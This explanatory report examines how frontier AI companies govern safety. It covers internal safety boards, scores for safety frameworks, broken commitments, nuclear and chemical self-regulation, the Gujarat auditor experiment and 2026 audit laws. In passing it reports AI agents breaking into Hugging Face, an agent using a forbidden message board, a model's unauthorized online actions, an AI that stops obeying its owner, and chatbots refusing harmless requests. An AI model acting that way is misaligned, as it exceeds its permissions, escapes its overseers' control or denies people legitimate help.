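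Tallarita thinks a stricter charter would not solve the problem. According to Matteo Gatti's Jotwell review of his article, a company with a perfect ban on putting profit first would lose investors to rivals with vaguer rules. Its staff could also leave for a company without the ban. Microsoft nearly hired away OpenAI's staff this way in 2023 without paying OpenAI's shareholders anything.

Tallarita's last argument concerns control. Because no contract can cover every future event, corporate law gives someone the right to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. That right is worthless if the unexpected event is an AI system that no longer obeys its owner, so he wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and dangerous pathogens.

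The argument about control applies less to reviews before release, when the company can usually still switch the model off. The argument about drift doesn't establish how quickly a body will drift, and one that holds out for five years while governments write laws would be useful even if it eventually gave in. Tallarita himself says that good corporate governance can help during the transition.

Jesse Fried and a co-author, Reiter, see the opposite danger. They argue that directors whose task is to protect humanity may sacrifice investors' money to that goal, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks self appointed mission guardians*. If investors come to agree, they will demand more control before they pay for the next data center, which would speed up the drift that Tallarita describes.

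### Can safety be made profitable?

Tallarita thinks the best hope for private governance is to "strike an alliance with the profit motive" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). The Harvard Law Review chapter considers one way to do this, which is to give employees a variable number of shares after three years, with more for meeting safety goals and fewer if accidents happen.

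Tying employees' pay to safety goals would work best for problems that appear quickly, such as a biased product. A researcher whose work contributes to a disaster in ten years would have sold her shares long before. Someone must also decide whether the company met its goals, and that person would control everyone's pay. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust. Even with an honest referee, employees who lose money for every reported accident would have a reason to report fewer.

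The chapter also considers debt that becomes more expensive if the company abandons its mission. One kind is a loan that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Another charges low interest but turns into shares if the founders give up the mission, which reduces everyone else's stake. With this money a startup could pay its engineers in cash instead of shares, and the remaining shareholders would lose by pushing the company to abandon its mission. However, few investors want to lend on such terms, and public-spirited lenders seem unlikely to supply anything close to what Anthropic raised from its stock-market listing.

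Tallarita also wants directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people who build AI. He suspects the board that fired Altman had too little distance because it included many AI experts. Mowshowitz made almost the opposite criticism of Anthropic's trustees, saying they knew too little about AI safety. A board could meet both demands by recruiting members from outside the field and giving them their own technical staff, but OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff.

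### What better design could fix

Defenders of internal oversight reply that companies have barely tried to build it properly. Most of the bodies described so far depended on management for members, information or money, and a company can change each of these arrangements.

The first choice is whether to put the safety board inside the company or in a separate organization, which can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow the board's decisions. Such a contract may be hard to enforce, because courts usually make a company that breaks a contract pay for the other side's losses instead of forcing it to comply, and a safety board loses no money when a company releases a dangerous model. Rights attached to a special class of shares, like those of Anthropic's Trust, are easier to enforce.

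A separate body could also serve several developers. It would learn from each of them and hold rivals to the same standard.

Small procedural rules matter too. A board will rarely block a release if it needs a two-thirds majority to do so and meets only when management calls it. Members should lose their seats only for misconduct, never for an unwelcome decision. They also need several sources of information, since managers' reports tend to be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports may be too pessimistic. An internal audit team, which checks whether the company follows its own procedures, is often more neutral than either.

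Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, wants companies to protect safety staff as well as boards. His model is the independent government agency, such as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for good cause. The bank pays its costs from interest on its assets, so Congress cannot threaten its budget each year. Without these protections, Caputo argues, presidents could have the bank overheat the economy before every election.

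Caputo applies this to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive chooses the group's members, but the board relies on them for information about dangers that is supposed to help it check him. Caputo would have the board ratify appointments, protect members from dismissal and set aside money that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products.

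The analogy is imperfect because the Federal Reserve's protections are in a law that only Congress can change. OpenAI could amend a company policy that protected its reviewers, as Anthropic amended its promise to pause. It could also dissolve the group, as it dissolved the superalignment team. Even a reviewer who could not lose her job would still profit from the company's success if she owned its shares.

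Better design would have prevented some of the failures. Axon's board, for example, could have stopped the drone announcement if it had held a veto. But protection against dismissal would not have helped with the break-in at Hugging Face, because the people who saw the early warning signs did not pass them on.

The larger difficulty is getting companies to adopt the designs. The more independent a safety body is, the more control management gives up, so the companies that most need such a body are the least likely to create one. A legislature could require them to create one. Caputo himself concludes that some outside regulation would still be necessary.

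### Comparing real companies with real regulators

Critics often list the failures of company boards and assume that a government would do better, which Zhang (2025) calls a fallacy in *Nirvana AI Governance*. The argument comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, who complained in 1969 that people compare a real market with an ideal government and then declare the market a failure.

Zhang finds three versions of this mistake in debates about AI:

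- People assume that the grass is greener on the other side. They point out that companies want profit but do not ask whether officials have the expertise, information and speed to do better.
- They assume that regulation is a free lunch. Zhang's example is a Chinese rule on generative AI that in effect tolerates no illegal output at all, which he says leads chatbots to refuse harmless requests.
- They assume that people could be different, and hold AI to a standard that human beings have never met.

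The first point matters for safety bodies because outsiders do depend on insiders. California's law and the EU's code of practice both ask developers to write their own safety frameworks, largely because lawmakers did not know what else to require. An official who had never seen OpenAI's test systems could hardly have noticed that an agent was using a forbidden message board.

But governments can buy expertise. The UK AI Security Institute had enough to catch Mythos 5's unauthorized actions online, although it has no power to stop a release.

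Zhang is less careful about markets than about governments. He writes that companies facing enough competition will reduce their risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", and that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. Research on corporate reputation supports that condition. But ordinary users cannot see whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they cannot punish companies for that risk.

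His test also applies to those who want better-designed boards. They compare real regulators, which have delays and staff shortages, to a board that no company has yet created. It would be fairer to compare how existing internal bodies and regulators perform.

### Scoring what companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the criterion, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

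The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. The governance group covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, company culture, and openness.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
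| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copies the best existing commitment on each criterion. The gap between this company and the median is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Immature science cannot explain most of that gap, because at least one company has already put each of the better commitments in writing. This supports the view that better design is possible, but also shows that most companies have not chosen it.

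Provisions for independent challenge were particularly weak. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also left unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

Stelling and colleagues had a small conflict of interest because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42's framework then came third, with a score of 24%. The researchers disclosed the conflict in their paper and published the reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

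The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people.

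The rankings depend on what the graders count. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, which covers only the text of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The safety index also puts Google DeepMind ahead, partly because it counts safety research and other work outside the framework.

None of these scores measures whether a company keeps its promises, so a careless company with a good legal team may outscore a careful one that writes little. Graders can see that a framework sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, but they often can't tell whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI's method gives fewer points for "we may" than for "we will", so an honest company that admits it might not pause will score below one that promises to pause and then doesn't. The scores can also go out of date quickly.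 Anthropic earned its 34% with a version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause.

### What happened to the promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks what companies do after they make a commitment. Gallagher's article on the group's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes companies that evaded, ignored or changed their rules.

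In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself at that level. The company called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

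Google's case resembles the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. In its framework, Google promises to run new tests when an update makes a model substantially better. An update to its Deep Think mode in February 2026 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said its tests of the older model covered the update, and later added that it had done further tests. A week afterward, the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

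In August 2025, xAI announced that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit did not apply to coding models.

Anthropic, and later OpenAI, wrote a second framework to comply with California's law. Gallagher describes Anthropic's as much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, so the company is legally bound only by vague promises.

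The most useful evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that anyone at Anthropic made an unreasonable judgment as a result. The pressure he describes is the conflict of interest at the center of this dispute, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. His account also shows that a stricter rule can make the conflict worse, because a company that tests its own systems then has more to lose by reporting the results honestly.

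A list of broken promises does not show how often companies keep them, because watchdogs look for violations and tests completed on time don't make the news. Two of the four cases also involve disputed interpretations. Still, each company resolved the doubt in favor of releasing its model, and no internal safety body is known to have objected.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries faced this problem before AI companies did. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, points out that society has long dealt with companies whose new technologies could both improve lives and do massive harm. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) look for lessons in films, broadcast advertising and airline booking systems. Chemical and nuclear plants are a closer match for frontier AI, because an accident at one can kill people who never did business with the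 company.

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association made its members join Responsible Care, a program with codes of practice on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbors. In its early years the program had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

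King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed about 3,600 American chemical plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used government data to compare each plant's toxic emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than nonmembers.

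Emissions fell across the industry in those years, so members did not necessarily become dirtier, and they may have had harder problems to solve. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for differences between members and non-members, and found that the program raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. A weak program can evidently protect a company's reputation without improving its behavior.

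The same two economists found a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that the program cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the company. The studies of corporate reputation are consistent with this explanation.

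### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who know from their own work where a plant is likely to cut corners. The team observes and interviews staff and writes a confidential report, and INPO then grades the plant. The utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses them in front of their peers.

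The utilities accept this because one company's accident hurts all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Another meltdown could have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor. The law also requires every operator to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

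Insurance puts more regular pressure on plants. The utilities' jointly owned insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a plant with poor safety pays higher premiums every year, even without an accident.

INPO's peer reviews have the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at each plant and can shut it down. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company acted on the problem only after the commission closed the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the utility's directors that the top managers were at fault, and the chairman and president left within about a year.

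Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after 1979, and plants ran for far more of the year. INPO's share of the credit is uncertain because the government tightened its own rules in the same period. Every utility also joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with outsiders as King and Lenox did. INPO and the commission also missed damage for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

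### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Chemical companies shared a reputation after Bhopal, but that was not enough to make their voluntary program, Responsible Care, reduce pollution. The nuclear industry also had inspections, insurance and a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers share some reputational risk but have little comparable inspection, insurance or regulation.

The Hugging Face break-in showed that one developer's accident affects the others, since it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. But a developer can also gain from a competitor's disaster if customers switch to its products. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could not take one another's customers and lost little by revealing their faults to one another. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth a lot of money to her employer.

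In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a limited peer inspection, testing each other's publicly available models and publishing the results. They did not inspect each other's security, management or unreleased models, which inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's peer-inspection body, would have examined first. A permanent institute with its own staff could protect trade secrets better than a visiting competitor, though it would still need the expertise of people who had worked for the companies.

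AI developers have no mutual insurer that plays a similar role, and it would be hard to create one. Nuclear insurers know roughly what an accident involves and how many reactors exist, while an insurer of frontier models would lack comparable information. It could start by covering smaller losses, such as break-ins by AI agents, and charge less to companies that monitor every test.

The widest gap between nuclear power and AI is in regulation. Anthropic takes in enough revenue in about eight minutes to cover California's maximum fine for a violation, whereas Peach Bottom's owner could not run its reactors for about two years and had to buy electricity elsewhere. An INPO inspector whom managers ignored could expect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to look into the problem. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can appeal to the company's own directors, but no American agency has the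 standing power to keep a frontier model off the market while it examines her objection.

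## Outside audits and who chooses the auditor

In 2026 American lawmakers and AI companies turned to third-party audits, in which an organization outside a company examines its safety claims. An outside auditor has no product launch to protect and no shares in the company. But audited companies usually choose their auditor, pay it and decide what it sees. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the client, so the audit firm can have a conflict of interest too.

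### How an auditor inherits the conflict

Even without offering a bribe, a company can influence its audit by asking several firms how they would approach the work and hiring the one whose answer it likes best. The firms notice who gets hired, and a reputation for leniency helps them win business.

The pressure on an auditor to go easy on a client depends on how much of the auditor's income comes from that client. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from each of four AI developers. A harsh report on one of them puts a quarter of its income at risk, and more if the other three start to worry about their own audits. A firm with 400 clients could lose one with little effect on its income. There are only a few large frontier developers, so a firm that audits them will depend heavily on each one unless it also has other clients.

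Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

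Lawmakers have long known about the problem and have done little about it. In 2002 the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the companies kept hiring and paying those auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed an outside auditor's incentives.

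An AI auditor also depends on the company for information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI systems use only public information and public products. When developers give assessors more access, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

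### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of whether a different arrangement makes auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit, because the government's own inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

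Under the court's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant operators all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

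Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
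- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges recheck a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

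Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles in chimney smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also placed 73% of their particle readings just under the limit, where a plant avoids trouble without looking suspiciously clean. In the rechecks, 19% of readings fell in that range.

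The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass, which left roughly one false pass in every twenty readings. Some of the improvement came from firms that worked under both systems at the same time. They reported fewer passes at plants where the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives to please the plant, not just from attracting more honest firms.

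About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the estimated drop in air pollution was too small to rule out chance. The average also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was smaller but still real, at between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

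Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. These penalties included cutting off a plant's water or electricity, which had happened to about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

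The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment or any other single part. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a friendly auditor. There is weaker evidence that accuracy bonuses helped by themselves, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not introduce the bonuses at random, so something else might have caused the jump.

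### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. A recheck works for smoke because a second laboratory can measure it again and should get nearly the same number. But two competent teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may use different methods and disagree in good faith, so it would be hard to tie their pay to accuracy. Auditors could still recheck simpler facts, such as whether a company's monitoring software was running on a given day.

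The other difference is that very few organizations can examine a frontier model properly, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the study's first year, enough for a lottery. But even if only three firms qualify, letting someone else choose among them would stop a developer from picking the most lenient.

Gujarat's old audit system had licensed auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of a ban, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. A government that licenses AI auditors but lets developers hire them would be repeating the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

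### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner in the DSB, is not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

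1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

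OpenAI already had close equivalents of the second and fourth layers in its Safety Advisory Group and its SSC. The promise of an outside auditor could change more, but the accord gives few details about it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method. An auditor who checks that controls operate "as intended" is also applying the company's own standard, so a developer that intends to monitor only half of its tests, and does so, would meet it.

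The accord's best provision has the outside auditor report directly to a board committee, so the committee no longer has to rely on the chief executive's account. Such reliance was the main weakness of OpenAI's old board. But the accord includes no promise to publish the report, so the public may never learn what the auditor found.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). A company that dropped its auditor would break a promise made in public with the president, which might embarrass it but would carry no fine. The signatories agreed to meet to set standards, and they write that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October Trump announced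 a federal "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. In June, by contrast, he had ordered a voluntary program under which the government would examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring.

### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heavier duties on the larger companies that build them.

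California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change in Illinois as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An annual audit might have helped settle the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini's Deep Think.

But each developer writes the framework that the law requires it to follow, which means much of an audit will consist of checking whether a company kept its own promises. Vague promises will make the audit easier to pass. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep a legally required framework alongside a more detailed voluntary one, and compulsory audits give companies one more reason to put as little as possible in the legal version. Developers also hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

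California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires AI developers to have an audit. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't address the more common conflict of an auditor hoping the company will hire it again next year.

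Each designated organization must report yearly to the state on its methods, funding and governance, but these reports need not cover the developers it audited. The state can suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest, among other faults, but has not yet written the procedures for doing so. A state agency must produce these procedures and the criteria for choosing auditors by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

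SB 813 became weaker on its way through the legislature. An earlier version analyzed by the California State Assembly would have created a commission to write both minimum and more advanced safety standards. Supporters had also wanted to protect developers from lawsuits if they met an approved body's standards. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. This is better for people harmed by a model, but gives developers less reason to volunteer. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

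The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business tie would likely impair its independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who speak up. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

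An earlier draft would have banned auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months before or after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job at the company right after giving it a favorable report. Under the law, the audited company also receives the report and can decide who else reads it, unless another rule requires disclosure.

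| | Does it require an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | What protects the auditor's independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | No, companies promise one voluntarily. | The company. | The auditor reports to an independent committee of the board. |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes, every year for large developers. | The developer. | The auditor must be an independent third party. |
| **California SB 813** | No. | The company, if it wants an audit. | Pay cannot depend on the result, and the state can suspend an auditor it has designated. |
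| **California AB 1405** | No, it regulates the auditors. | The company, from a public registry. | Rules on jobs and financial ties, with removal from the registry for breaking them. |

All four leave the choice of auditor to the company. Illinois has the strongest audit requirement, and California has the most thorough rules on the auditor's behavior. From 2029 at the earliest, a developer in both states could face a compulsory audit under Illinois law and rules for its auditor under California law.

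### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer and have continuous access to its models and processes. An ordinary audit describes a company at one moment. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

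Outside researchers reported on the intrusion into Hugging Face with access that OpenAI had agreed to give. Access by invitation can help reconstruct a known incident, including what the agents did and which controls failed. It is much less useful for investigating warnings that the company hasn't recognized, because the company won't invite anyone to look into them. For example, the OpenAI managers who dealt with the server crash before the intrusion had not heard about another team's earlier warning. An embedded evaluator who could read both teams' reports might have connected them.

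Working closely with a company could also make an evaluator less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An embedded evaluator who spends each day with the engineers and hears why delays hurt may start to see the launch date as they do. The Gujarat results give some reason for hope, since audit firms with existing ties to the industry became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator is at the company every day.

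Refusing a salary from the developer would remove only part of the conflict. Access to an unreleased frontier model is valuable to a small research group because it leads to publications, donations and influence. A group that loses its access after a critical report loses these benefits even if it never took a fee. The most important terms are therefore whether the company can end an evaluator's access and whether the evaluator can publish without permission. Under a voluntary pledge, the company decides both unless a contract fixes them.

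### Levels of assurance and the shortage of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed plan for making outside audits stricter. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper on why companies might race. The plan sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organization. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any deception that would affect the conclusions.

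Labeling audits this way would make it harder for a company to pass off a light inspection as a thorough one. A reader who hears only that "independent experts reviewed the model" cannot tell whether they studied the company's internal records for a year or tested its chatbot for an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best current practice. They recommend it for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently promise to catch a developer determined to deceive.

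The plan covers the company as well as its models. Auditors could interview staff and see records of how the company makes safety decisions and divides its computing power. An auditor with those rights could have checked whether OpenAI's superalignment team was getting the 20% of computing power it was promised.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and industry in either direction. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A separate body, whose standards the government would approve, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

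The main obstacle to outside audits is a shortage of qualified people. Most of those who understand frontier models well enough to audit them work for frontier developers or used to, and developers can pay far more than an audit firm. Independence rules make the shortage worse, because a one-year waiting period excludes an engineer who left OpenAI last month and knows where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the tension when they call for the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. Several in this group work for organizations that test AI systems or insure against their failures, so they might benefit from that growth. An industry that sells audits will tend to recommend more of them, though this does not make the plan wrong.

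Auditors also need standards to measure against. At a hearing on AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarizes public meetings. She said a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality. The objection is sound, even though the Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits. If nobody can say what a good audit is, a registry mostly helps bad auditors look official. The usual remedy is to write the standards while doing audits, and companies have little reason to help until they expect to be audited.

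### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Some scholars would give private auditors the job of a regulator. The government would decide how safe AI systems must be and license several private organizations to work out detailed standards and certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, calls this "regulatory markets". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that accepts oversight from a licensed body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

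The argument for private verifiers is that legislators know less about these systems than the companies do, and that a rule written today may not fit next year's models. Private verifiers can hire specialists and revise their standards quickly. If there are several, they can try different methods, and the government can learn which work. Ball also wants them to oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost every week and a license for one model would soon be out of date.

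Lawmakers have begun to act on the plan. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law setting up a trial with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them.

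The essay objects that if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete on leniency rather than quality. Ball recognizes this risk and includes safeguards, with the government supervising every verifier. The government can revoke a lenient verifier's license, but it first has to discover the leniency. Gujarat's regulator had the same power and still received false reports because nobody was rechecking the readings. With AI, the evidence may take even longer to appear, because a verifier that overlooks a 1% risk of catastrophe will look competent 99 times out of 100.

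Protection from lawsuits makes a certificate much more valuable to a developer, which strengthens the temptation to find a verifier who will grant one. It also weakens the threat of damages that would otherwise push the company toward caution. Ball limits the protection to misuse by customers, so a developer whose own agents broke into another company could apparently still face a claim. That limit is sensible, but the protection would still cover misuse by criminals and terrorists, which is one of the main dangers that frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent.

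### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for poor safeguards. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay claims when something went wrong, whereas a lenient auditor normally keeps its fee.

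The worst losses may be too large for anyone to insure. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model now instead of in three months earned the company an extra $500 million and carried a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of insurance. The insurer's expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 million, so waiting would save the company about $100 million in premiums but still leave it about $400 million worse off. The premium alone would make delay worthwhile only if the insurance covered more than $50 billion.

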